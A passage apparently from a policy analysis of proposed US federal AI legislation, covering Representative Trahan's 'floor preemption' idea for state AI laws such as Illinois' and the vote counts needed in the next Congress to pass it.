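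On 19 November Trahan proposed narrowing preemption again through "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. This could be hard to apply. If the federal law required audits every six months and incident reports within 15 days, Illinois' law would be weaker on audits but stronger on reporting. Courts could compare the laws one duty at a time, but companies would then still face some of the differing state rules they want to escape.

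Obernolte has not endorsed the change. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in November that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer version before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require two-thirds of both chambers. A statute that preserves stronger state laws will therefore probably need Republican votes.
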